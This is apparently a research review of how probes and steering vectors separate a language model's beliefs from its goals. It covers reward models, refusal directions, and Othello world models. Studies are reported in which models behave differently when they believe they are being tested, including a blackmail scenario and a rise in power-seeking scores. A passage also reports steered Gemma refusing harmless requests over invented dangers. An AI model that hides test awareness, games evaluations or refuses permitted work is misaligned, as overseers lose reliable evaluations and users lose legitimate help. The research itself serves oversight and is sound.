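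Adding the vector to a harmless task made even the evil persona choose that task, contrary to its description. This suggests that the vector changed which task Gemma favoured, rather than making Gemma follow its persona's description more closely.

On Qwen, the same procedure moved the choice by about 6 percentage points at most, although the probe predicted Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's. Reading a preference accurately therefore doesn't guarantee that one can change it. The Qwen pilot used only ten pairs of tasks. Qwen also sends different tokens through different parts of the network, and other researchers have found that such models respond less to simple steering.

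Gemma's preferences don't depend on this vector alone, either. Removing it from the activations left about 98 to 99% of choices unchanged, even at the layer where adding it had the most effect. Removing a random direction changed more choices. Gemma presumably represents the same preferences in other ways too, so deleting the vector would not remove them.

The choice seems to be represented in later layers than the preference. Gilg and colleagues listed the same two tasks in both orders and copied the activations at the end of one prompt into the other. Copying them at all layers reversed the model's choice in 57% of cases. Copying them at a single layer worked best at layers 28 to 34, after the layers where steering worked. Part of what they copied was a position, because the copied activations still changed which position the model chose about 31% of the time when both tasks were replaced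 with unrelated ones. A probe that read those activations might detect a decision already made, which belongs to $D$ rather than $U$ in $D(B, U)$. The preference probe avoids this problem because its training prompts each contained one task and no choice.

### True statements score higher

Gilg and colleagues also applied their probe to 500 true and 500 false simple factual claims that both models reliably judged correctly. They tested two versions, one in which the model was asked to say the claim and one in which the claim appeared as the model's answer to a question. True claims scored higher on average, by about 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen true claim would outscore a randomly chosen false one about 91% of the time on Gemma and 82% on Qwen.

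These models may use the same activations to represent truth and value, in which case an edit to one would also affect the other. Alternatively, the models may prefer to say true things. Developers train assistants to be accurate, so a request to state a falsehood is an unattractive task, and a probe for attractive tasks should give it a low score.

When the researchers told Gemma that it was a compulsive liar disgusted by accuracy, the gap went from +1.9 to −1.84. This only slightly favours the second explanation, because the persona's preferences about telling the truth had changed but the facts had not. An instruction to lie also reversed the text encoder's scores, so the probe may have been responding to the wording. Another difficulty is that ordinary truth probes can reverse too.

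In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and it should answer every question wrongly. After a few examples, the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones. A similar probe for ethics also reversed. Both probes were probably detecting which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true or ethical one. Including opposite-day conversations in the training data made the factuality probe more robust, but it still reversed on questions about the model's consciousness during a long conversation on that subject, though its scores for basic science hardly changed.

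So a vector that scores true statements highly, but whose scores reverse when the model has to lie, could represent either a preference or a belief about which answer people expect.

### Signs of entanglement

Lu, Song and Wang (2025) make the strongest claim that truth and value share a representation, in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported or opposed 175 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and found the direction along which its activations varied most. That direction tracked the model's answers closely (a correlation of 0.89). They then asked the model whether statements about alphabetical order were right or wrong, and found the corresponding direction. The statements' positions along the two directions had a correlation of 0.995.

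Moving the activations along the value direction also changed the model's factual answers and the reasoning that led to them. For example, the model reasoned that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary because "i" comes before "h". Lu and colleagues found similar effects in eight models.

These results fit entanglement, but both tasks require a verdict, with the model supporting or opposing a statement, or calling it right or wrong. A single direction for agreeing and disagreeing would produce the very high correlation, since each task divides the activations into two groups. Lu and colleagues lean towards a similar explanation, describing the direction as a signal of assent. They predict that it would have little effect on a sum like 3 + 8, where there is nothing to agree with. In the smallest model they tested, the direction matched the model's own answers better than the correct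 ones. Steering this direction may therefore change what the model endorses without changing its knowledge of the alphabet.

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, avoid that problem by asking for ratings of two unrelated qualities, grammar and morality. They took 17 actions, from very good to very bad, and wrote sentences about each with varying numbers of grammatical mistakes. People's ratings of grammar and morality were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05), but Qwen2.5 7B's had a correlation of 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a correct sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water. Bad grammar did not lower its moral ratings, so the effect ran only from morality to grammar.

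Whether a sentence is grammatical is close to a plain fact, so confusing grammar with morality looks like value distorting a factual judgement. In another version, the sentence mentioned an irrelevant object, such as a cheap or expensive watch on a nurse's wrist. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of economic value followed morality (0.73) much more than the watch's actual price (0.24), and the newer GPT-5.4 nano showed a weaker effect. But the models were rating the whole sentence, and an act such as donating a kidney arguably has economic value. Asking directly what the watch costs would be a more convincing test. When Cho and colleagues reversed the component of the activations along a morality vector, the confusion largely went away, so value and fact may be separable here even though they usually mix. Most of the closed models they tested did not confuse grammar with morality.

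### An experiment that would decide

To separate the two explanations of the truth result, researchers need cases where the model has no reason to prefer truth to falsehood. Suppose the task is to count the words in the sentence "The Great Wall is in Peru". The model probably doesn't care whether the sentence is true, and researchers could check by letting it choose between this task and counting the words in a true sentence. If its choices show no preference but the vector still gives the true sentence a higher score, the vector carries information about truth as well as preference. If the gap in scores disappears, the earlier result probably reflected a preference for saying true things. Researchers could also test unwelcome truths, which models seem to avoid stating despite knowing they are true.

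That would settle what the vector responds to. To learn what it changes, researchers could add it to the model's activations at the words of the false sentence, then ask a question whose answer depends on the claim, such as which currency a visitor to the Wall needs. If the vector makes the model believe the sentence, the model should answer Peruvian soles. If it only makes the model like saying the sentence, the model should still recommend yuan but repeat the sentence when given the choice. A random vector of equal size would again serve as the control. Lampinen and colleagues also used Gemma 3 27B, so it should be possible to subtract the part of the preference vector that overlaps with their more robust factuality direction and test whether the rest still predicts choices.

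Gilg and colleagues don't report checking whether steering leaves factual judgements unchanged, and two of their results suggest that it might not. When they subtracted the vector throughout a conversation, Gemma refused harmless requests because of dangers it had made up. They also subtracted it from one passage of a long business document that contained nothing improper. Gemma then reported an ethical problem in 49% of trials, compared with 2% when they did the same to a neutral passage elsewhere in the document. Gemma may have disliked the passage and looked for a reason, or it may have misread the passage as describing wrongdoing, which would be a change of belief.

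### What goes into a reward model's score

Reward models provide another place to look for preferences, because their purpose is to score answers. A developer usually builds one from a language model by replacing the part that predicts the next token with a part that produces a single number. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, describe this score as a weighted sum of the activations at the end of the answer:

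$$r(x,y) = h_{x,y} \cdot w$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer, $h_{x,y}$ the final layer's activations and $w$ a list of weights. The training data consists of pairs of answers with a note of which one a person preferred. Training adjusts the network so that the probability of preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

In one example, a reward model gave 1.23 to a short, accurate description of mitochondria and −0.92 to a long, inaccurate one. The difference of 2.15 corresponds to a 90% chance that a person would prefer the first. Because the descriptions differed in both accuracy and length, the scores don't show which of these mattered.

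Huo and colleagues trained probes on the activations of reward models to predict six qualities of an answer. For correctness, which had two possible labels, the probes were right about 65 to 75% of the time. They predicted complexity more accurately, but the probes for five reward models all scored exactly 90.9%, so some may have always predicted the most common label. Even a successful probe would show only that the activations contain information about a quality, and the reward model's score might not depend on that information.

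Other researchers break the score down with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into the reward model, so each score comes from a few features that people can inspect. *SAFER* (2025) looks for the features that differ most between preferred and rejected answers, and has GPT-4o pick out the ones about safety. Features found by comparing good answers with bad ones can easily reflect a difference other than quality. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), high-reward reasoning was longer than low-reward reasoning, and as the title indicates, a feature that seems to detect good reasoning may only detect whether a solution is complete.

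Some of what drives a reward model's scores is present before preference training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score every word in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built from Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built from Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about love and friendship. The difference remained when one developer trained both kinds on the same preference data, and the original language models already differed in the same way.

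### Can a learned reward be read back?

When a developer finetunes a language model to earn high scores, the reward may leave a trace that someone can recover. One method needs only the model's output probabilities. In the standard mathematical account, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by an amount that grows exponentially with its reward. Reversing this gives

$$r(x,y) = c(x) + k\,\log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}$$

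where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the probabilities before and after training, $k$ is a positive constant, and $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a given question. An answer that became twice as likely therefore had a higher reward than one that became half as likely. Christian and colleagues used a version of this formula that gives less weight to words neither model would say. Treating Llama as if it were a finetuned Gemma, they found that "Freedom" had the highest implied reward and "Love" the second lowest.

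The formula works for almost any two models, as that comparison shows. Suppose finetuning teaches a model that the Space Needle is in Paris. "Paris" becomes more likely and "Seattle" less likely, so the formula assigns a reward to saying "Paris". It would assign the same reward if the model had learned to prefer that answer while knowing it was false. Armstrong and Mindermann identified this problem, in which a reward for doing whatever the agent does fits every change in behaviour.

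Probes might do better because they use the model's internal activations. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, finetuned several small models and trained probes to recover the feedback. When the feedback only marked answers as good or bad, the probes were right at least 99.8% of the time. But the good and bad texts differed in how harmful they were, which a probe could detect whether or not the model had learned any reward. Accuracy was about as high for models the researchers had rewarded for toxicity, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because swapping the labels doesn't change how easily a classifier can separate two groups.

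In a harder test, rewards depended on how positive each word was, on a scale of −4 to 4. The probes mostly got the sign right but hardly recovered the ranking, with correlations of 0.02 to 0.09. One probe gave "precious" a value of −0.81, compared with its true value of 2.7. The models may not have learned such fine distinctions, since the predictions were worse for words the models rarely used.

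Recent results on larger texts are mixed. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that the deeper layers of a language model in training correlate with both human preferences and reward scores. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) found that a linear probe identified the reply people preferred in about 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. An earlier version of the study reported 84.5%. Kirin also points out that such a probe can't be used to determine whether each reply has a value of its own or whether preference exists only in comparisons, as in rock-paper-scissors. A linear probe gives the same result whether it scores the difference between two sets of activations or scores each set and subtracts, so using one already assumes that each reply has a value on a common scale.

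A probe that seems to find a model's own preferences may instead have found its beliefs about which replies people like. The model that learned about invented flaws in reward models had learned what would earn a high score before it had any tendency to exploit them. A probe that recovered those scores at that stage would not have found a goal. To find one, researchers would need to show that changing the signal changes what the model chooses, as Gilg and colleagues did for Gemma.

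### When "value" means the chance of being right

Scores for correct answers have a particular ambiguity. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to predict, from a model's activations, whether it would solve a problem. They found that fewer than 1% of the activations were enough for this, and called them value neurons, after brain cells that respond to how rewarding something is. In their set-up, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the value at any point is

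$$V = P(\text{correct}) \times 1 + P(\text{wrong}) \times 0 = P(\text{correct})$$

The utility of a correct answer equals 1, so it drops out of the formula and leaves only a probability. A model could estimate its chance of success without caring whether it succeeds. If the utility could vary, a fall in the value might mean that the model was less confident or that it cared less, as with a model-free agent's stored values. A reward model's scores are ambiguous in the same way. If new training convinced it that cakes bake at 450°F, it would give accurate recipes lower scores, even though it valued accuracy as much as before.

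Xu and colleagues zeroed the top 1% of value neurons in one early layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, a model trained to solve math problems, and measured its accuracy on five tests.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| School mathematics | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| Science questions | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| Factual recall, first test | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| Factual recall, second test | 27.2% | 24.2% |

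Setting random neurons to zero barely changed the mathematics score. If the value neurons had represented a desire to be right, removing them should presumably have worsened the model's recall of facts too. The pattern looks more like damage to its reasoning. Xu and colleagues call these results preliminary, partly because some value neurons have unusually large activations, and removing such neurons could disrupt a network regardless of what they represent.

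Reversing the reward would help separate the belief from the preference. Suppose a model reads a solution and is 90% sure that it is correct. Submitting it normally has a value of 0.9. If researchers then tell the model to produce a wrong answer, and it adopts that aim, that value falls to 0.1, while its belief that the solution is correct should stay at 0.9. A signal that stays high would be tracking correctness, and one that falls would be tracking what the model is trying to achieve.

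## When steering changes behaviour, has it changed a belief or a goal?

Subtracting Gilg and colleagues' preference vector made Gemma report an ethical problem in an ordinary business document. Even a vector fitted to a model's own choices may therefore change what the model believes. Most steering vectors are made more crudely, by taking the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of texts that differ in some quality, such as patience. When the steered model chooses differently, its beliefs, preferences or decision procedure could have changed, depending on what else differed between the two sets.

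### What a difference of averages contains

If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets and $h(x)$ is the model's activations for text $x$ at some layer, the steering vector is

$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

Suppose the activations are roughly a sum of features, $h(x) = \sum_i z_i(x)\,d_i$, where $d_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $z_i(x)$ is how strongly the text has that feature. Then

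$$v = \sum_i (\bar{z}_i^A - \bar{z}_i^B)\,d_i$$

where the bars are averages over each set. A feature that is equally common in both sets cancels out. Every other feature stays in the vector, in proportion to the difference.

*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Mráz and Shenk, 2026) compares short-term with long-term answers to the same question. For a question about planning a project, the short-term answer was "What we can deliver in the next 30 days" and the long-term one was "What position we want in 10 years". The second answer looks further ahead, but it is also more abstract and less urgent. If long-term answers average 2 units higher on time horizon and 1.5 higher on abstraction, the steering vector is $2d_{\text{time}} + 1.5d_{\text{abstract}}$, and adding it makes the model more abstract too. Collecting more pairs averages out accidental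 differences, but not a difference that nearly every pair shares. Removing that would require concrete long-term answers and abstract short-term ones. Mráz and Shenk acknowledge that their vector does not isolate time horizon.

### Patience or confidence in being paid

Mráz and Shenk built their vector from 400 questions and added it to Qwen3-32B's activations while the model gave advice about money. A typical prompt asked whether the user should take $100 now or $200 in 365 days. Over many amounts and delays, the model recommended the later payment 55% of the time without steering, 80% when steered towards the long term and 36% when steered towards the short term. For a ten-year delay, the smallest later payment that the model recommended waiting for was more than 56 times as large under short-term steering as under long-term steering. A random vector had smaller effects, and their direction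 didn't consistently depend on the vector's sign.

Mráz and Shenk describe this as a change in the model's preferences about time, but a change in belief could have the same effect. The value today of a promised sum $y$ is

$$p\,\delta\,y$$

where $p$ is the probability that the money arrives and $\delta$ is how much a payment at that delay counts compared with one now. Suppose that before steering the model gives a promise of $200 next year an 80% chance of being kept, and that $\delta$ is 0.625. The last column of the table is what the model would pay, today, for insurance from a completely reliable company that pays $200 next year if the promise fails.

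| | $p$ | $\delta$ | Value of the promise | Value of the insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 0.8 | 0.625 | $100 | $25 |
| More patient | 0.8 | 0.75 | $120 | $30 |
| More confident of payment | 0.96 | 0.625 | $120 | $5 |

Either more patience or more confidence in the payment makes the promise worth $120, so no choice between money now and this promise can show which one changed. Choices about the insurance can, because patience raises its value and confidence lowers it. The experiment didn't include an insurance offer or a question to the model about how likely the payment was.

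The prompts asked for advice, so steering may instead have changed how patient the model thought the user was, or how much it thought the user could earn by investing $100. It may also have changed how well the model plans. When Mráz and Shenk added the same vector while the model drew up travel itineraries, moderate long-term steering raised the share of common-sense checks the itineraries passed, and short-term steering lowered it. The strongest long-term steering also lowered it, probably because it made the model less coherent. The money results above come from that same strength. In a companion experiment, it amounted to 36 to 63% of the activations' usual size, compared with 6% for Gilg and colleagues' vector.

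### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

A language model that declines a request may have judged it harmful, or it may just have a habit of declining requests that look a certain way. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for the two at different positions in a chat model's input. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the few formatting tokens that follow it.

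Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so most examples can't show whether the activations reflect harmfulness or refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore examined harmless requests that the model refused and harmful ones that it accepted. At the end of the instruction, the activations for these exceptions resembled those for equally harmful requests, but at the end of the formatting tokens they resembled those for requests that got the same response. The difference between average activations gives a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles.

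Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers couldn't tell the two apart from refusals alone. They then followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answered "No" for a request about baking a cake. It switched to "Certainly" when they added the harmfulness direction, but not when they added the refusal direction.

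The first result is more convincing. A vector that only produced refusals should not make a model say "Certainly", so the harmfulness direction does seem to change a judgement. The second is harder to interpret because "No" is a typical word of refusal. When the request was about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". The direction may produce "No" regardless of the model's judgement of the request. If so, the answer about the cake doesn't show that the judgement stayed the same. The researchers accept, in a discussion of their write-up, that the direction may elicit words of refusal rather than a decision to decline. Having the model answer with one of two arbitrary letters would avoid this problem.

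The harmfulness direction may also partly reflect how the instruction ends. *HARC* (2026) extracts both directions in the same way from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, but *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that in 71 of 75 training runs, readings along the harmfulness direction depended largely on the instruction's last token. If more of the harmful examples than of the harmless ones ended in a full stop, for instance, the difference of averages would include punctuation. Punctuation is unlikely to explain why the model changed its answer about the cake, but it could explain some of the clustering.

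Zhao and colleagues call both the harmfulness reading and the refusal reading beliefs. In the terms used here, only the harmfulness reading is plausibly a belief, and it is ambiguous in the same way as any belief about what is good, because harm is partly a matter of values. The tendency to refuse is closer to the decision procedure. Neither direction corresponds to caring about harm. A model might judge a request harmful and comply because it doesn't care, or because it cares but something later in the network prevents a refusal. The two readings would look the same in either case.

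*SteeringControl* (2025) cites an earlier finding that steering refusal can lower scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A model steered to refuse less may guess at questions it would once have declined to answer, so its score could fall without any change in its beliefs.

### Persuading a model that it isn't in a test

Steering a model's answer to the question "Is this conversation a test?" looks like a good candidate for the belief edit that evaluators want, because the question is factual.

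*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering towards test awareness made models carry out harmful hypothetical tasks more often. On tasks with real data, the effect varied between models, and steering Qwen3 towards unawareness doubled how often it carried out harmful ones. A belief edit could explain these opposite effects, because a model that wants to look safe should be more careful when it thinks it is being tested, while one that regards tests as make-believe should be less careful. But nobody knows what these models wanted before the steering, so almost any result could be explained this way.

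One way to tell is to give the model a known habit that depends on the belief. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write type hints (optional labels in Python code) during tests but not in ordinary use. Steering then made it behave in tests as it did in ordinary use. They had computed the steering vector from the model before this training, so it couldn't have been a vector for the new habit. It presumably changed something the habit depended on.

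In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) chose a more arbitrary habit. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on documents about a fictional family of models that put the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are in a test, then trained Qwen not to mention tests in its reasoning. They derived the steering vector from pairs of prompts that stated the situation outright, for example that the model was talking to a real user or to an evaluator. The table shows how often § appeared in answers to three sets of prompts.

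| | No steering | Towards a test | Towards ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 40.8% | 0.2% |
| Real users' conversations (WildChat) | 14.8% | 37.5% | 0.9% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 90.6% |

The same direction was a poor predictor of whether the model would produce §. When one prompt that would produce § was compared with one that would not, the direction's reading just before the model began to reason was higher for the first prompt about 48% of the time (the median over four sets of prompts). Guessing would give 50%. Gilg and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen, where a direction predicted choices well but steering with it barely changed them.

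One possible explanation is that the model can reach the same belief by two routes. The pairs of prompts stated what kind of conversation it was in, so the vector may represent being told that this is a test. Ordinary prompts don't state this, so the model has to infer it from cues such as a multiple-choice format. If later layers use both sources, adding the first would produce § even though the model normally relies on the second. The cues may also change with model size. According to *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), larger models rely less on a prompt's format and more on its context.

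The result also depends on exactly which belief an experimenter tries to edit. A system prompt saying that the model was in ordinary use lowered the rate of § on TruthfulQA only from 99.9% to 97.9%, but one saying that this was not an evaluation lowered it to 0.5%. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a model can be in ordinary use and under evaluation at once.

These experiments show that something like a belief about tests changed, but they don't show that the model's goals stayed the same. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a vector whose effect is similarly ambiguous, made from pairs of prompts about how an answer would be graded. Steering away from automated grading made a model give better answers even when they would earn lower scores. The model may have believed that no automated grader would see its answers,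 or it may have cared less about its score. A reader who replied to the post split the vector into a part about who does the grading and a part about the criterion, and measured the model's personality with each.

| | Agreeableness | Machiavellianism | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 77 | 34 | 19 |
| Whole vector | 62 | 34 | 33 |
| Grader only | 68 | 44 | 42 |
| Criterion only | 70 | 27 | 13 |
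| Random vector | 78 | 31 | 24 |

The vector's two parts moved power-seeking scores in opposite directions, which was partly hidden when steering used the whole vector. A belief about who grades the answers gives a model no obvious reason to want more power. But the model might still answer personality questions differently for a machine than for a person, so these scores don't prove that its goals changed.

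A random vector is also a weak control, because it probably has little to do with any concept the model uses. The UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency Team used a stricter one when it steered GLM-5 in the simulated office where a model can blackmail an executive. According to gentic.news, vectors made from pairs of texts unrelated to alignment changed the model's behaviour as much as vectors for test awareness did. If unrelated concepts have effects this large, a change in the blackmail rate doesn't show that steering changed the model's belief about whether it was being tested. *SteerCheck* (2026) lists further reasons for caution, including vectors that stop working when the prompt changes.

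### More confidence and the same wrong answers

Sometimes steering appears to change a belief but not behaviour. In *Confidence is Not Competence*, Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict whether a model would solve a problem before it started. They used 423 problems that the model had solved and 423 that it hadn't, matched for length and topic, and the probe was correct about 74% of the time. They then steered the model along the probe's direction. On hard mathematics problems, the probe's estimated chance of success rose from 0.04 to 0.97, but the share the model solved stayed at 8.4%. Results on logic puzzles, coding and planning were similar. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that the belief reflects the model's reasoning but doesn't influence it.

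That conclusion is too strong, partly because of how they measured the belief. The probe's estimate is $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ again keeps the result between 0 and 1, and the steering vector was $w$ itself. Adding $\alpha w$ to the activations changes the number inside the brackets to

$$w \cdot h + b + \alpha\,\lVert w \rVert^2$$

so a large enough $\alpha$ always raises the estimate. Getting from 0.04 to 0.97 takes an increase of about 6.7, whether or not the rest of the network uses this direction for anything. The experimenters certainly changed the probe's reading, but they may not have changed what the model believed.

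Suppose steering did change the model's belief about its own ability. Someone who becomes convinced that they can lift 200 kilograms will still fail to lift it, but that doesn't mean the belief has no influence on what they do. It should affect whether they try. Researchers could test for this in a model by letting it skip problems, giving it one point for a right answer and taking one away for a wrong answer. If $p$ is the model's probability of success, attempting a problem is worth $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ points on average, so a model that wants points should attempt it when $p$ is above one half. If steering made the model attempt problems that it used to skip, the belief would be influencing its choices as expected, although the model would lose points as a result.

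### Beliefs and the answers they favour

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, measured behaviour that depends more directly on the belief in question. They told Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, for example, that Fiat made the Infiniti QX, which Nissan made, and then asked who made it. While the model reasoned, they copied its activations into a separate run in which it had to describe what they represented. Their measure is the share of descriptions that mentioned Nissan minus the share that mentioned Fiat, so it is positive when the true answer comes up more often.

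To test whether these states guide the answer, the researchers found activations that represented only the answer the model was not going to give and added them repeatedly during its reasoning. For factual questions and questions about what a pronoun refers to, this shifted the balance between the two answers in the intended direction in 66.7 to 85.4% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Any shift in that direction counted, even if the model's answer stayed the same.

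This is evidence that the states affect what the model says, but it is less clear that they are beliefs. Activations that represent Fiat could come from believing that Fiat made the car, considering the idea, or planning to say "Fiat". The study's comparisons suggest the last. For Gemma, attributing the false claim to an encyclopedia instead of an anonymous Reddit post lowered the measure by 0.18. Telling the model to treat the user as authoritative, instead of trusting its own knowledge, lowered it by 0.49. A measure of belief should respond more to the change of source, because an encyclopedia is better evidence than Reddit about who made a car, while an order to defer to the user is mainly a reason to say something different.

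The researchers did rule out the possibility that the presence of the wrong answer alone explained the effect. Mentioning it in a neutral sentence lowered Gemma's measure only from 0.45 to 0.34, while asserting it lowered the measure to −0.35. A follow-up question could test whether the model's belief has changed. If adding the activations for Fiat makes the model believe that Fiat built the car, the model should also send an owner with a faulty engine to a Fiat dealer.

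### Right angles don't guarantee separate effects

Researchers often report a low cosine between two directions as a sign that the model represents two things separately. A low cosine alone is weak evidence of this, because almost any two directions in a large network are nearly at right angles. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, and two random directions in a space of that dimension typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value.

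*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) proves, for a simplified network, that editing one feature causes only limited distortion when the features' directions have low cosines, meaning they are almost at right angles. But real networks have many layers, and later layers can combine two separate numbers in ways that make one depend on the other.

Take an agent that stores the value of coffee, $u = 10$, in one activation and its probability, $p = 0.8$, in another. The two directions are exactly at right angles. Suppose a later layer computes the probability that the agent uses in all its decisions as

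$$p' = p + 0.05\,\max(0,\,u - 10)$$

which is a kind of wishful thinking. Lowering $u$ to 5 leaves $p'$ at 0.8, so this steering looks like a clean goal edit. Raising $u$ to 12 makes $p'$ 0.9, and the agent will now bet more on there being coffee. The directions haven't changed, but one push leaks into belief and the other doesn't. (Raising the value also does more to the agent's choice of room when coffee is likely than when it isn't, but that is how expected utility is supposed to work and isn't leakage.)

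Directions with separate effects don't have to be at right angles. Suppose an agent has a probability $p$ of 0.8 and a value $u$ of 10. It stores $p + u$, which is 10.8, and $u$, and a later layer subtracts the second number from the first to recover $p$. Adding the same amount to both numbers raises only the value, while increasing just the first raises only the probability. The cosine between these two directions is 0.71. If an engineer instead chose a value direction at right angles to the probability direction, it would change only the second number. Raising that number by 0.3 would increase the value to 10.3 but also lower the probability to 0.5.

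Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found a dependence of the first kind in real networks. They computed one direction for a compliant persona and another for refusal. The cosine between them was −0.18 in Llama 3.1 8B and −0.28 in Qwen2.5 7B, so adding the persona direction subtracts little of the refusal direction. Yet steering Llama towards the compliant persona lowered its refusals of harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%. Then removing the persona direction restored refusals to 96.8%, while removing a random direction made no difference.

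That restoration is weak evidence that the persona signal was responsible, because the researchers removed the direction at the same layer where they had added it, which mostly undid their own change. Removing it two layers later still restored refusals to 85.9%, which is better evidence. Adding the refusal direction early in the network didn't bring refusals back, but adding it late partly did. Zhong and Li infer that the model still computes that it should refuse, and that the persona affects whether this reaches the output. They didn't check whether the steered model still judged the requests harmful. More than half of its answers were incoherent or otherwise degenerate, so the steering did a lot of damage besides changing the persona.

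Geometry can't replace a check on what else changed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a check that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023. After an intervention on one property, probes for other properties should give about the same readings as before. This check may be too easy to pass at the layer where the steering happens. If a probe's direction $w$ is at right angles to the steering vector $v$, then $w \cdot (h + \alpha v) = w \cdot h$, and the reading can't change however much the steering affects the rest of the network. The wishful agent would pass at that layer and fail at the next. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) even found vectors that signal a concept's presence where they are added and its absence in later layers. Researchers therefore need to probe later layers and check behaviour too. Checking behaviour is easier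 for agents in mazes because fewer things can go wrong.

Forcing two steering directions apart doesn't solve the problem. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that was warm but not sycophantic. Steering against sycophancy lowered its warmth score from 61.5 to 26.5, and adding an ordinary warmth vector raised it only to 30. They then changed the coordinates of the activations so that they could set each trait without moving the other. Warmth recovered to 42 or 43, still well below its original score, even though they were steering towards more warmth. They think part of the remaining loss is intrinsic, because being warm partly involves agreeing with people.

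## What do agents in mazes and grid worlds show?

A board game or a maze contains few enough facts for researchers to list them all, so they can check what an edit changed more thoroughly than in a chatbot. The best-known case, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is a network trained on Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

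### Flipping a disc

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of squares, not the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because a version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well.

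The researchers trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's activations. The best were wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with 26% for similar probes on an untrained network. They then worked backwards. To turn a white disc black, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe read a black disc:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

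Here $x$ is the activations, $p(x)$ is the probe's reading, $B'$ is the board with one disc changed, $L$ measures the mismatch between $p(x)$ and $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size.

If the model used this board to choose its predictions, it should now predict the legal moves for $B'$. Li and colleagues counted each illegal move the model predicted and each legal one it missed. The edit cut these mistakes from an average of 2.68 per board to 0.12. For boards that no legal game could produce, it cut them from 2.59 to 0.06.

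Few edits to any network come closer to changing only a belief, since one changed fact explains nearly all the new predictions. But this model had almost no goals that the edit could have affected, because it had learned to predict random legal moves and preferred none of them. For the same reason, the experiment can't show that the model's information about the board could serve different goals, as Dennett's definition of belief requires. A better test would use a network trained to predict either winning or losing moves, depending on a marker at the start of the game. Flipping a disc in its representation of the board should then change both kinds of prediction to fit the new board.

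When the researchers changed a disc's colour at one layer, the next layer restored the original, presumably because the list of moves still implied it. The change lasted only when they repeated it at every later layer. A false belief planted in the coffee agent had a similar weakness, because the agent kept receiving evidence against it.

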